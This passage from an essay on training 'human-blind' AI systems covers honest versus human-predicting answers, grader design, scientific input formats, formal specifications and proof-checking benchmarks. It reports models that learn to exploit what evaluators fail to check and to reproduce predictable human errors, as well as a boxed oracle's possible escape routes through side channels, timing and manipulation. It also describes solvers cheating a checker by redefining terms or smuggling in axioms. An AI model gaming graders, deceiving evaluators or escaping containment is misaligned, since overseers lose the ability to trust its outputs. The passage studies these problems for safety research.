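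An AI with good intentions could also have reasons to control what people see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that an assistant that fully shares a person's goals may still do best by withholding information, for example when the person makes more mistakes with all the information than with some of it. To choose what to withhold in that case, the assistant needs a model of how the person makes mistakes, which a human-blind solver would lack.

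### Honest answers and predicted answers

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has analysed what happens when an AI knows more than the people who train it. Suppose people write answers to many questions, keep those they are most confident about, and train an AI to reproduce them. The AI could learn what Christiano calls the intended policy, which is to answer honestly to the best of its ability, or the instrumental policy, which is to predict what a person would say and give that answer. Both policies fit the training data as long as the people were right.

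The policies give different answers when people are mistaken or can't see what happened. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the example of a diamond on a pedestal, where the observations look the same whether or not the diamond is still there. An AI that simulates a human says the diamond is there in both cases, while one that translates its own knowledge into words says so only when it's true.

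Training can even favour the instrumental policy. According to a comment on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, if the training answers contain predictable errors, an AI that reproduces them fits the data better than an honest one. If the engineers who wrote the training answers always ignored friction in long pipes, a solver would score best by ignoring it too. A question also usually has many correct answers in words, according to the same comment, and choosing the one a person would have written takes a fairly good understanding of how people think. A solver that only outputs a flow rate in litres per minute has much less to predict about how a person would answer.

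In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano considers whether designers could prevent the instrumental policy by hiding information about people, and relates the idea to the work of Kumar and Garrabrant. One way for an AI to arrive at the instrumental policy is to reuse a model of humans that it already has, which it couldn't do if it had no information about humans. In practice, Christiano expects some information to get through, because any human artefact contains hints about how its makers think and which concepts come naturally to them. He thinks a moderate amount might be harmless, though it would make him quite uncomfortable.

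An AI can also learn how its judges think when information about people is hidden from it. Its internal picture of a well may be very different from an engineer's, so it must translate between the two to answer questions. It could learn to predict what the engineer would conclude from the readings the engineer would see, and report that conclusion. Christiano argues that the training answers alone contain enough information to infer how people picture the world. This part of the argument applies only when people supply the answers, so it has much less force against a solver that learns from measurements or proofs.

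Christiano's broader objection is that the approach amounts to "security through obscurity", a term from computer security for protection that fails once an attacker learns how the system works. Designers would rely on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from an AI that keeps getting better at working things out. He prefers methods that are safe even if the AI has a good model of humans and of its own training. He concedes that hiding the information defeats his specific arguments for why the problem is hard, and says he might return to this approach if others failed.

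The objection is strong for a solver that keeps learning from people, since each round of answers gives it more information. It is weaker for a solver that people train once and use for a limited range of tasks, because the facts need to stay hidden only while it is in use.

It is also hard to check whether the hiding has worked. A commenter on the same post considers training a second network to extract the forbidden facts from the first, and penalising the first whenever the second succeeds. But the second network may learn the facts for itself, in which case its success doesn't show that the first network contained them. Mutual information would avoid this problem only if the designers could repeat the whole training in many worlds with different kinds of humans, because within one world it can't capture something that is true of everyone, such as our tendency to skim long documents.

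In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Christiano's preferred alternative was to change the training so that it no longer favours predicting human answers. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up written after work with him, reported many problems with the proposal and patches for some of them.

### Judging results and judging reasoning

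People can grade a system's result or the process that led to it. For example, an engineer can grade the result by measuring a pump's flow, or grade the process by reading the solver's reasoning and marking one step as sensible and another as hard to follow.

Garrabrant and Shah discussed this difference in February 2021. Shah thought that the task matters most and that the source of a system's feedback matters much less. If so, people could supervise the training of an excellent physics system without teaching it much about themselves. Shah had in mind methods such as iterated amplification, in which people with AI helpers break hard problems into easier ones and a new system learns to do the same.

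Garrabrant replied that these methods ask people to supervise the reasoning as well, which brings in the richness of human thinking even if the task avoids it. Shah agreed that results can be fairly independent of people, but said feedback on the process will contain a lot of information about them, unless there happens to be some correct way to judge reasoning that doesn't depend on human nature. He guessed, using a number he admitted was made up, that process feedback might multiply the information about humans in a physics system by ten. For a sales or marketing system, it might add 1%, because the task itself already involves so much information about people.

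His original claim is therefore partly right. The task sets the minimum a technical system must learn about humans, and the kind of feedback determines how much more it learns. Garrabrant suggested that the excess might be small if the supervisors followed instructions so strict that well-meaning aliens could do the job almost as well. A listener objected that people would still reveal things through side channels. In the pump example, two engineers with the same checklist could still differ in which steps they found suspicious.

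Neither of them thought dropping process feedback had no drawbacks. It removes a safeguard, because a system that learns only from results may reach them by strange reasoning that nobody has examined. Shah said it would be "really rough" to do without such feedback. He also thought a science system without human models was the safer choice at somewhat above human ability. He found such a system much more frightening far beyond that level, where one seeking more resources could quickly learn about people for itself.

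Garrabrant thought that after perhaps twenty years of work, inspectors looking inside a system might be able to tell its thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people. He had no hope that they could tell whether it was modelling people to help them or to manipulate them. If all thinking about people is forbidden, inspectors need to make only the first, easier distinction. Garrabrant said this had become his strongest reason for forbidding it, although it was missing from the essay he had inspired in 2019.

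Garrabrant wanted research on both approaches because their risks differ in kind and neither satisfied him. Shah thought success was more than a hundred times likelier with human oversight than with the other approach, and would not have moved resources away from it. He still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales.

### Graders that are not people

If feedback on results can be nearly free of human information, a machine could provide it. A proof checker can grade proofs, a test suite can grade programs, and a simulator can grade pumps. Let T be the task, Y the solver's answer and G the grade. If a fixed rule f determines the grade from the task and the answer alone, then for any fact X about people

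$$G = f(T, Y) \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(X; G \mid T, Y) = 0$$

A grade that doesn't depend on who gives it adds no information about people beyond what the task already contained. A human grader's mark does depend on the grader, so it may add some.

A sound proof checker removes the reward for agreeing with the user. A request to prove a theorem suggests that the user believes it, and if the theorem is false, a system trained on approval may still offer a plausible argument for it. The checker would reject every such argument. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a verifiable reward does favour agreement over correctness, the grader has been specified wrongly, whereas a reward learned from human preferences reflects the raters themselves.

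The most direct evidence comes from an extra experiment by Wen and colleagues. Instead of rewarding the model with an imitation of human ratings, they used an answer key for the questions and the full set of tests for the programs, about 34 per problem. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted grew much less than it had under the original training. On programs, the evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right. On questions, however, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure", because the answer key had rewarded only the choice of answer and not the explanation.

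Automating the grading does not by itself stop a system from learning its judges' weaknesses. The original programming experiment also used an automatic grader, which accepted any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Wen and colleagues had designed it to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and its grades matched human judgements almost as well as one person's matched another's. One program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The model had learned what people fail to check, although no person had graded its output during training. The simulated users in the therapy experiment were likewise automatic graders that imitated people.

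What a solver learns from an automatic grader therefore depends on what the grader's designers put into the rule. A solver trained on a pump simulator that ignores corrosion would learn to use cheap steel. That mistake is dangerous, but it reveals little about people except that someone left corrosion out of the simulator.

A proof checker tests each step of a finished proof but has no access to the search that produced it. Its test therefore can't replace the inspection of reasoning that Shah wanted to keep, though it may look like process feedback without the human information.

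Many tasks have no such grader. Some lack one for practical reasons. No simulator can yet predict everything a new drug does in the body, and a pump's bearings may take ten years to show their faults. Experiments can supply these grades without relying on anyone's opinion, but they are slow and expensive. For other tasks, success is a human response. A machine can measure whether the handle needs less than 100 newtons of force, but how comfortable the handle is depends on the villagers who use it. Whether a theorem is interesting or a mechanic can follow the repair instructions also depends on people. An automatic grader for those instructions would have to predict what confuses mechanics, and a solver trained against it would also learn what confuses them.

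## Scientific input formats that need no language

For some scientific questions, nobody has to write an instruction or judge an answer. The best-known AI system for such a question is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, the protein model that Shah cited. A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biochemists write each of the twenty standard amino acids as a letter, so they can write a protein as a string, usually hundreds of letters long. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold takes the string and predicts the shape.

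### What goes into AlphaFold and what comes out

A user of the 2024 version of AlphaFold, AlphaFold 3, starts with a small structured file. The sample file in Google DeepMind's public code package, *AlphaFold 3*, contains a sequence of 298 letters, labels for two copies of the chain, a random seed and a few lines of bookkeeping. The program first searches databases for similar sequences from other organisms. If two positions tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) describes the next steps. One part of the network works out how every pair of units in the molecule relates. Another starts from randomly placed atoms and removes the randomness step by step until it has a position for each atom.

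AlphaFold 3 gives the user five structures by default, according to *How does AlphaFold 3 work?*, part of a course from EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute. Several confidence scores come with them. One runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how well the prediction around each atom would match an experimental structure. *Fold or flop*, an assessment of AlphaFold's predictions, gives the usual bands, in which 90 or more is very high and less than 50 is very low. Another score estimates how far one part of the molecule may be out of place relative to another. Abramson and colleagues trained the confidence scores by comparing predicted structures with true ones, so making a prediction more convincing to a reader could not raise its scores.

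The file can describe much more than one chain. This example has a very short protein, a molecule of ATP, which cells use as fuel, and a magnesium ion:

```
{
  "dialect": "alphafold3",
  "version": 4,
  "name": "job1",
  "modelSeeds": [7],
  "sequences": [
    {"protein": {"id": "A", "sequence": "MKTSYIAKQR",
       "modifications": [{"ptmType": "SEP", "ptmPosition": 4}]}},
    {"ligand": {"id": "B", "ccdCodes": ["ATP"]}},
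    {"ligand": {"id": "C", "ccdCodes": ["MG"]}}
  ]
}
```

The code SEP attaches a phosphate group to the amino acid at position 4. A ligand is a smaller molecule that binds to a protein, and the format treats ions as ligands too. The short codes come from a standard chemical dictionary. For molecules without a code, users can write a SMILES string, which spells out atoms and bonds as text, according to *JSON Specification*, a guide to the format. They can also specify bonds between particular atoms. On 428 known structures of proteins with ligands, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligands far more accurately than the classic program Vina, even though Vina was given information from the solved structures and AlphaFold 3 was given only sequences and SMILES strings.

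People still leave small traces in such a file. The job name is free text, and the latest version of the format adds an optional description in words for each chain and ligand, as *Input Format* explains. The network predicts from the sequences, modifications and ligands, so neither field should affect the structure, and an operator could blank both. Seeds can carry a less obvious trace. One example in the guide uses 42, which is popular with programmers because of a joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. A random number generator can pick the seeds instead. SMILES also allows several spellings of the same molecule, so ethanol can be CCO or OCC. This is leakage from wording, like an engineer's choice between two equivalent sentences, but standard software can easily remove it by rewriting every SMILES string in one agreed form.

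The choice of molecule could still reveal a good deal about a drug company's plans, but little about how to manipulate its staff. The free web version, AlphaFold Server, narrows this choice because it offers only a limited selection of ligands, ions and modifications, according to EMBL-EBI.

### Weather and DNA

A weather model doesn't need a user to choose its input. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere, one current and one from six hours earlier. Each snapshot has a grid of 721 by 1,440 points, with 227 numbers for each point. Five of these describe conditions near the ground, such as temperature and rainfall, and the rest give six quantities, such as wind and humidity, at each of 37 levels of the atmosphere. That makes about 236 million numbers per snapshot. GraphCast outputs a snapshot in the same format for six hours later, and can feed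 it back in to forecast up to ten days ahead. Weather agencies produce the input snapshots from measurements on a regular schedule, regardless of who wants the forecast, so the input contains no information about the user.

AlphaGenome, which the same company released in 2025, takes a stretch of DNA up to a million letters long and returns thousands of rows of predicted laboratory measurements, such as how active its genes would be in different tissues. To find out whether a mutation matters, a researcher runs the model on the DNA with and without the mutation and compares the results.

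AlphaGenome's input contains no language, but it may come from a patient. Two people's DNA differs at roughly one letter in a thousand, so a million letters contain about a thousand differences, which is often enough for anyone with a matching record to identify the patient. An interface without language can therefore leak many bits about a person, but these bits describe the patient's body and would hardly help a system trying to manipulate an operator.

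### Why so little input is enough

The developers of these models chose the question each one answers before anyone used it. AlphaFold always predicts the shape of a molecule, and GraphCast always predicts the weather six hours later. These questions are fixed, because every user asks the same thing about a different object. An open question lets users say what would count as a good answer, as in the nurse's request for a pump that one person can work all day.

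People at Google DeepMind chose the question AlphaFold answers when they decided that protein shapes were worth predicting. But they made that decision once, and users don't have to explain their own purposes. A student and a drug company that submit the same file are asking the same question, even if they want the answer for different reasons.

Scientists in these fields had also agreed on a notation for their own use. Biochemists were writing proteins as strings of letters decades before AlphaFold, and those strings contained no information about the biochemist. According to OpenFold's documentation, OpenFold3, another structure predictor, likewise takes a file that lists proteins, nucleic acids and ligands. Engineers have a comparable notation for the dimensions of a pump, but none for how well the pump suits a village clinic.

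Measurement matters just as much. Laboratories can determine a protein's shape by experiment, and forecasters can check a forecast against the weather that follows, so users don't have to explain what a good answer would be. The flow rate of the nurse's pump can also be measured, but somebody first has to decide which flow rate is good enough.

Sometimes a person with an open request can still use a fixed-question model by giving the goal to a separate program. For example, if a biologist wants a protein that sticks to a virus, an ordinary search program could propose sequences, run AlphaFold on each one together with the virus protein, keep the most promising and vary them. AlphaFold would never receive the goal, though it might be possible to infer it from the series of candidates. An engineer could do the same for the clinic with a simulator that takes a drawing and returns the flow and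 the force on the handle. Even a protein of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences, so the search needs a good way to choose which ones to test.

### Telling a design model what to make

A design model makes such proposals directly from a description of what the user wants. Many design models work much like AlphaFold 3, in which the network turns random positions into a structure that fits given information, called the conditioning. In AlphaFold 3 the conditioning is mainly the sequence, for which nature has already determined the structure, whereas in a design model it is the user's request, which many structures might satisfy.

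The request can be a single number, which reveals almost nothing about the user beyond the value they want. MatterGen, a Microsoft model that designs crystals, accepts target values for properties such as stiffness or magnetism. Its developers asked for crystals with a bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. They had one of the proposed crystals made in a laboratory, and its measured bulk modulus was 169 gigapascals.

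Protein designers usually need to describe a shape. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys how design models let them do so. RFdiffusion takes a label for each amino acid that marks it as part of a helix, a strand or a loop, and a table of which parts should touch. For a chain of 100 amino acids, the labels alone can hold up to 158 bits. Proteina takes a type of fold from a catalogue of 1,336, which is just over 10 bits. RFdiffusion3 takes its constraints from a structured file, according to RosettaCommons, much as AlphaFold takes its molecules. These inputs contain almost no information about people. But biologists usually want a protein that performs a particular function, and they have to work out for themselves which shape would do it.

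ESM3, another protein model, also accepts keywords for function. It converts the user's text into entries from a vocabulary of 68,103 terms, which its developers derived from two catalogues of protein functions. Specifying one entry takes about 16 bits. The vocabulary filters out tone, so polite and rude requests for the same function produce the same entries. It also reflects which functions biologists have named, and a user can't request one that has no entry.

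Developers also have to build each kind of input before anyone can use it. Lee and colleagues point out that adding a new property to ESM3 would require a new way to encode it, changes to the training procedure and possibly extra networks. They propose using ordinary text to avoid this work.

### What text adds

Their own model, Prompteina, designs proteins from a written description of properties such as the number of helices or compactness. It did better than all six competing models on 15 of 18 tasks. The table below compares it with the best model that takes labels or structured inputs. The first three rows give the percentage of designs with the requested property. The other rows give the rank correlation between the number requested and the number obtained, where 1 is perfect.

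| Requested property | Prompteina (text) | Best model with labels or structured inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Broad class of fold | 96.0 | 96.7 (Proteina) |
| Specific architecture | 51.1 | 27.5 (Proteina) |
| Compactness | 76.7 | 39.3 (Chroma) |
| Number of helices | 0.94 | 0.87 (RFdiffusion) |
| Number of strands | 0.88 | 0.92 (RFdiffusion) |
| Number of sheets | 0.64 | 0.82 (RFdiffusion) |

Text let one model handle all six properties, but RFdiffusion was better at strands and sheets because its users can label every amino acid. The models also differ in their training and construction, so the table does not isolate the effect of text.

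A second experiment comes closer to isolating it. Claude Opus 4.6, a general language model, researched 20 target proteins and wrote 200 specifications per target for designs that should bind to it. It wrote them in whatever form each design model accepted. Lee and colleagues then scored the designs with a program that predicts binding. Prompteina scored 0.455, 14% better than the 0.400 of Complexa, the model they had built it from. Complexa received only the target, a range of lengths and some contact points.

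Lee and colleagues also tested descriptions with parts removed. Descriptions of the fold alone scored 0.362, and adding the overall shape raised this only to 0.364. Both scores are lower than Complexa's without any description. Nearly all the benefit came from describing the surface where the two proteins touch, including its size. When the text requested between 8 and 30 amino acids on that surface, the average number followed the request closely for every target. A numeric field could convey that request as well as a sentence does, but RFdiffusion3 and BoltzGen, the other models that Claude wrote for, have no such field. Neither model benefited from Claude's specifications. RFdiffusion3 scored 0.237 with them and 0.251 without, and BoltzGen scored 0.359 with them and 0.376 without.

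In a laboratory test, nine of 89 Prompteina designs bound to GM2A, a protein involved in a rare disease. An earlier attempt with 30 designs from another model had produced none that bound. This shows that the designs can work outside a computer, but nobody ran the same campaign without text.

Text has also done well at specifying function. In *InstructPro2*, Novak, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how well the features of a designed protein matched those requested, on a scale up to 100. InstructPro2 scored 74.8, compared with 62.2 for Pinal, another text-based model, and 52.5 for the larger version of ESM3. However, ProGen2 scored 53.3 although it takes no description of function, so a model can evidently get a fair score without following the request. The descriptions were also close to lists of keywords. Novak and colleagues built them mostly from summaries of up to three entries in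 InterPro, a catalogue of 49,677 protein features. Choosing three entries conveys about 44 bits of information, and a user could do it from a menu without writing any sentences.

Novak and colleagues also tested whether adding a chemical formula to the text description improved the model's predictions. When they added the ligand's formula, written as a SMILES string, the average error in the shape of the binding pocket fell from 2.53 to 2.24 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). In 124 cases where the ligand was new to the model, it fell from 2.41 to 1.81. Other measures barely changed, and for antibodies, adding the target's sequence made no consistent difference. These results are all computer predictions, but they suggest that a formula helps most when the molecule is unfamiliar to the model.

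Research on crystals has produced similar prompts. *Periodic Materials Generation using Text-Guided Joint Diffusion Model* (2025) introduced TGDMat, which accepts either a short prompt that puts the formula and crystal system into stock sentences or a long one with more detail, including bond lengths. *Robust and Efficient AI Frameworks for Scalable Material Design and Property Prediction* (2026) reports that TGDMat outperformed earlier models, including versions of them with text added. But the long prompts contain much of the answer, such as bond lengths that someone looking for a new battery material would not know.

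Text input has a drawback for human-blind design that these scores don't measure. Prompteina processes its prompts with two versions of Qwen3, a general language model, each with 8 billion parameters, so the whole system contains a human model even if every prompt is about helices. Some systems use narrower text encoders. InstructPro2's comes from PubMedBERT, a model of biomedical writing. *LapidaryEngine* (2026), a conversational system for generating crystals, uses an encoder for scientific text that its developers trained to match descriptions with crystal structures. Such training rewards the encoder for keeping geometric details and may lead it to discard a writer's tone, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

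An operator could also standardise the wording. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrasing a prompt made little difference to Prompteina's control of structure, so a program could put every request into the same stock sentences without losing much. The user could then fill in a form instead of writing a prompt.

### The limits of a form

AlphaFold is strong evidence that an AI system can answer a fixed scientific question without any account of what its user wants. It is much weaker evidence about open-ended requests. In the design work on CD45, a protein on immune cells, Claude, a general language model that had read the research, decided what to ask for. It planned the fold of each design and the size and chemistry of its contact surface. Prompteina could take the whole plan, but BoltzGen accepted only ranges of helix, sheet and loop, and RFdiffusion3 accepted only an instruction to avoid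 loops and, in some designs, labels for individual atoms. Because a general language model did the planning, the experiment does not show that a human-blind system could have handled the open part of the task.

A form can capture some of what the nurse needs. It could have boxes for the flow, the depth and the force on the handle, but it would have one for lead only if its designer had thought about drinking water. It probably wouldn't have one for whether the nearest town sells the right washers. If the form has no box for something the clinic needs, the nurse must leave it out or ask the builders to add one, which may mean retraining the solver. To avoid this, users would need a formal language for defining new requirements themselves.

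## Formal specification languages as the only way to set tasks

A specification language gives its users a fixed stock of symbols and rules for combining them, so they can state requirements that no form's designer listed in advance. Like any formal language, it has a syntax and a meaning, and here the meaning of a task is the set of answers that would be right. It also needs a test that decides whether a proposed answer belongs to that set. Logicians write

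$$a \models \varphi$$

when answer *a* satisfies specification *φ*.

In a small language for pumps, each task might consist of a quantity, a comparison sign, a number and a unit, as in `flow >= 0.15 L/s`. This example means the set of all designs that deliver at least 0.15 litres of water per second, and a simulation of the flow checks whether a design belongs to that set. The string `flow >= plenty` breaks the syntax, so a program can reject it before it reaches the solver.

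If operators could set tasks only in a formal specification language, the solver would not need to learn English, and its input would not include the nurse's polite wording. Some English would remain, because most formal languages let authors add comments and choose names, such as `handle_for_grandmother` for a variable. A program can delete the comments and replace the names with numbers without changing the meaning of the task. It is harder to standardise which of several equivalent formulas an author chooses.

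### From single tests to complete languages

Software engineers already use specifications of very different strengths, which Lahiri arranges on a range from tests to domain-specific languages. A request to remove duplicates from a list shows how most of them differ. Suppose the user wants to drop every number that occurs more than once, so that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 3, 4.

| Kind of specification | Example | What the machine does |
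|---|---|---|
| Test | `dedupe([1,2,3,2,4]) == [1,3,4]` | Runs the program on this one list |
| Code contract | `assert set(out) == {x for x in nums if nums.count(x) == 1}` | Evaluates the condition whenever the program runs |
| Logical contract | `ensures forall x :: x in out <==> multiset(nums)[x] == 1` | Tries to prove the condition for all possible lists |
| Domain-specific language | A message format: one byte gives a length of at most 100, then that many bytes of text follow | Generates the program from the specification |

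The test shows which reading the user meant, but a program that returned 1, 3, 4 for every list would also pass. The code contract covers every list the program receives, but it catches errors only as they occur. The logical contract states the same condition in Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs, and a verifier can prove that the program meets it before anyone runs the program. Neither contract specifies the order, so 4, 3, 1 would satisfy both.

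A specification in a domain-specific language, a notation for one narrow job, can be complete enough for a compiler to generate the program. Lahiri gives the example of 3DGen, whose specifications of message formats compile into provably correct C or Rust code for reading those messages. It has produced such code for 20 standard network formats. A powerful solver adds little in such cases because the specification already determines the program. Solvers are most useful for tasks that can be stated briefly but are hard to carry out.

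Lahiri points out that at every level the user is the only authority on whether the specification itself is right.

### Theorems, timing and trade-offs

In mathematics, the specification is the statement of a theorem. The Erdős–Straus conjecture holds that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions of the form 1/x. For example, 4/5 is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. In Lean the conjecture could look like this:

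`theorem erdos_straus : ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧ (4 / n : ℚ) = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z`

The symbols ∀ and ∃ mean "for every" and "there exist". Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so the ℚ is needed to make the division exact. No program can decide for every statement of this kind whether it has a proof, so the solver has to supply a proof, which the test then checks.

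Temporal logic describes behaviour over time. It adds to ordinary logic the symbols G, for "always from now on", and F, for "now or at some later moment". The formula

`G (handle_down → F water)`

requires that every push on the handle eventually brings up water. A push today could bring water next year and still satisfy it, so engineers often use versions with time limits, such as F[0,2] for "within two seconds". If a design has finitely many states, software can check the formula against every possible sequence of them. This makes temporal logic useful for controllers and communication protocols.

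Engineering design usually involves a trade-off, which engineers write as an objective with constraints:

$$\min_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_1(x) \le 0,\ \dots,\ g_k(x) \le 0$$

For a shelf, f could be the weight, and g₁ the amount by which the shelf sags beyond 2 millimetres under a load of 50 kilograms. It is easy to test whether a shelf meets the constraint, but much harder to test whether it is the lightest that meets it, since that takes a proof that no lighter shelf would do. An operator who wants a simple mechanical test can ask for a shelf of at most 3 kilograms instead of the lightest one.

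### The hand pump as a formal task

Suppose an engineer measures the clinic's well and finds the water 30 metres down, deeper than in the earlier examples, and settles on a flow of 0.15 litres a second. A cubic metre of water has a mass of 1,000 kilograms, and a reasonable hand pump might turn 60% of the effort into lifted water. The person at the handle must then supply

$$P = \frac{\rho g h Q}{\eta} = \frac{1000 \times 9.81 \times 30 \times 0.00015}{0.6} \approx 74 \text{ watts}$$

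where ρ is the density of water, g is gravity, h is the lift, Q is the flow in cubic metres a second and η is the efficiency. The engineer might write the whole task like this:

```
find       design x
minimise   purchase_cost(x)
such that, at a lift of 30 m,
           flow(x)            >= 0.15 L/s
           input_power(x)     <= 74 W
           peak_force(x)      <= 150 N
           stroke_rate(x)     <= 40 per minute
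           lowest_grip(x)     >= 0.7 m
           highest_grip(x)    <= 1.5 m
           width_in_well(x)   <= 100 mm
           lead_in_wet_parts(x) <= 0.25 %
```

Each name, such as `flow`, stands for a function that computes a number from a design. Somebody has to define these functions, usually in a simulation program, and the definitions are part of the task. Without them, the name `grip` would have no meaning to the solver.

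The requirements also affect each other. At 40 strokes a minute, 74 watts is about 110 joules per stroke. If the person pushes only downwards, with at most 150 newtons, the hand has to travel at least 0.74 metres, and the limits on grip height allow about 0.8 metres. With the earlier version's 100-newton limit, the hand would have to travel 1.1 metres, so no design could meet the specification. A solver could find this contradiction without any knowledge of people, but the engineer would have to decide which limit to relax.

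The engineer made many decisions while writing these lines, including replacing "one person" and "all day" with limits on power, force and reach, all of which come from human bodies. At 74 watts, the pump would suit a healthy labourer better than a patient recovering from illness. Halving the flow would halve the power to 37 watts, but the clinic would get 270 litres an hour instead of 540. The nurse might well prefer that, but the solver's input contains no record of the choice.

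The specification leaves out the efficiency used in the calculation, so the solver is free to choose a more efficient pump. At 70% efficiency, the same flow would take only 63 watts. But the solver's objective is the purchase price, so a slightly cheaper pump that takes the full 74 watts scores better. In general, an optimiser will use up whatever the constraints allow. The engineer remembered the lead, but the price excludes repairs, and the 30 metres may be the depth in the wet season or the dry one.

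### The provability oracle

The strictest interfaces of this kind, such as Yudkowsky's Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, accept only theorem statements and return almost nothing. In this literature, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a standard list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics. The design comes at the end of an imagined conversation in which Alice keeps proposing safer machines and Bob keeps finding fault with them.

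Alice starts with an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety depends on its builders' ability to give it that goal and no other, and that they would lose much of the benefit of a system that can act. Alice moves the machine to a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob suggests that it could send signals through the currents in its circuits. Alice runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware, and Bob objects that it could still manipulate the people who read its answers.

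Alice then offers to tell the AI nothing about humans, which amounts to human-blindness. Bob answers that it might deduce a lot by looking at its own code. She limits its answers to a few bits, and he points out that the timing of an answer also carries information. She fixes the timing and proposes to ask which of two policies would be better for the world. Bob says that nobody could trust the answer, since a hostile system could use it to steer the future.

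In Alice's last design, people choose the theorem in advance. The machine outputs a proof in ZF, a verifier reduces it to a single 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that the system might work but says it is now useless.

Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that was open when Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue. Bob asks how the answer would save the world. Alice thinks the machine could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob, who works at MIRI, grants that certain fields would advance by decades, but he thinks his own would gain a week or a month. He and his colleagues very rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove, and most of their work is thinking up the theorems. When Alice asks whether the machine could suggest theorems too, Bob worries that it would hide a trap in them. A machine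 that proposes a framework for building AI has a rich output channel and many ways to influence what people build.

Bob's complaint about usefulness is strong for a young field still looking for its definitions. It is weaker in fields where people already know what they want to prove, perhaps including computer security. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) name several valuable tasks they consider very well specified, including secure computers, blockchains and privacy protocols. They think it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. This seems optimistic for a whole computer, because the statement has to define "access" broadly enough to include break-ins nobody has thought of yet. Their claim is more plausible for a single component, such as the program that checks passwords.

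Proofs about programs would make the oracle more useful but somewhat less safe. The solver would have to return the program along with the proof, and ten thousand lines of code can carry much more information than a single bit. The proof covers only the properties in the specification, so the solver can choose everything else about the program.

*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* proposes twenty uses for a godlike version of the machine, such as encryption that resists quantum computers, the best design for an AI chip and a profitable stock-trading algorithm. Commenters objected that many of these are hard to formalize, and that the imagined oracle formalizes loosely stated problems by itself, whereas a theorem prover normally needs formal input. The author answered that the list was meant only to refute the claim that such provers would not help at all, and estimated that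 two or three of the uses were practical. One commenter said that finding the right theorem would be the hard part of the trading idea, much as Bob had said about research at MIRI.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Pure mathematics has a large stock of existing questions. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) turned some of these into a working interface much like Alice's. Bloom chose 65 of the most interesting and difficult problems that were open in August 2026, which became 68 tasks. Each task is a Lean statement, and the solver must return a Lean proof of it or its negation.

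Earlier benchmarks of open problems mostly required a concrete object that a program could check, such as a graph with certain properties. Most open problems require a proof of a general claim, which a theorem statement can express. Letting the solver either prove or disprove the statement also reveals less about what its author believes than asking for a proof. Of the five conjectures that one model eventually resolved, two had the opposite answer to the one Erdős had expected.

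Writing the statements took judgement. Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. When a problem had several possible meanings, he chose the one that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest, for the benchmark. The choice of interpretation can decide the answer. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports an earlier system that resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that one of those Erdős problems used the word "density", which has several definitions in number theory. The system disproved the claim for one definition and proved it for another, and the question is still open for a third.

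The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks for the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. Because the format required statements that could be proved or disproved, Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each value. They took 50 of the 68 statements from an open library of formal conjectures. Software translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed each translation.

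#### How Comparator checks an answer

A solver could cheat by attacking the check itself, so running its file through Lean and looking for errors is not enough. Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator, a program meant to withstand such attacks, from the organisation that develops Lean. The operator supplies a trusted file that contains the theorem statement, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of the proof. The solver supplies a file with the same theorem and a real proof.

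Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because a Lean file can contain code that runs during compilation. It then compares the two statements and every definition they depend on, and rejects the answer if anything differs. Otherwise, a solver could redefine "prime" so that no number is prime, which would make any claim about all primes trivially true. Next, it checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, since a solver could otherwise add the conjecture as an axiom. Finally, it replays the whole proof through the kernel, Lean's core proof checker.

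According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, an operator can add a second kernel, so that a false proof would have to pass both. The operator still has to trust Comparator itself, the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware. Like any proof checker, Comparator takes the operator's statement as given.

#### Scores

Adamczewski and Bloom gave five general language models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

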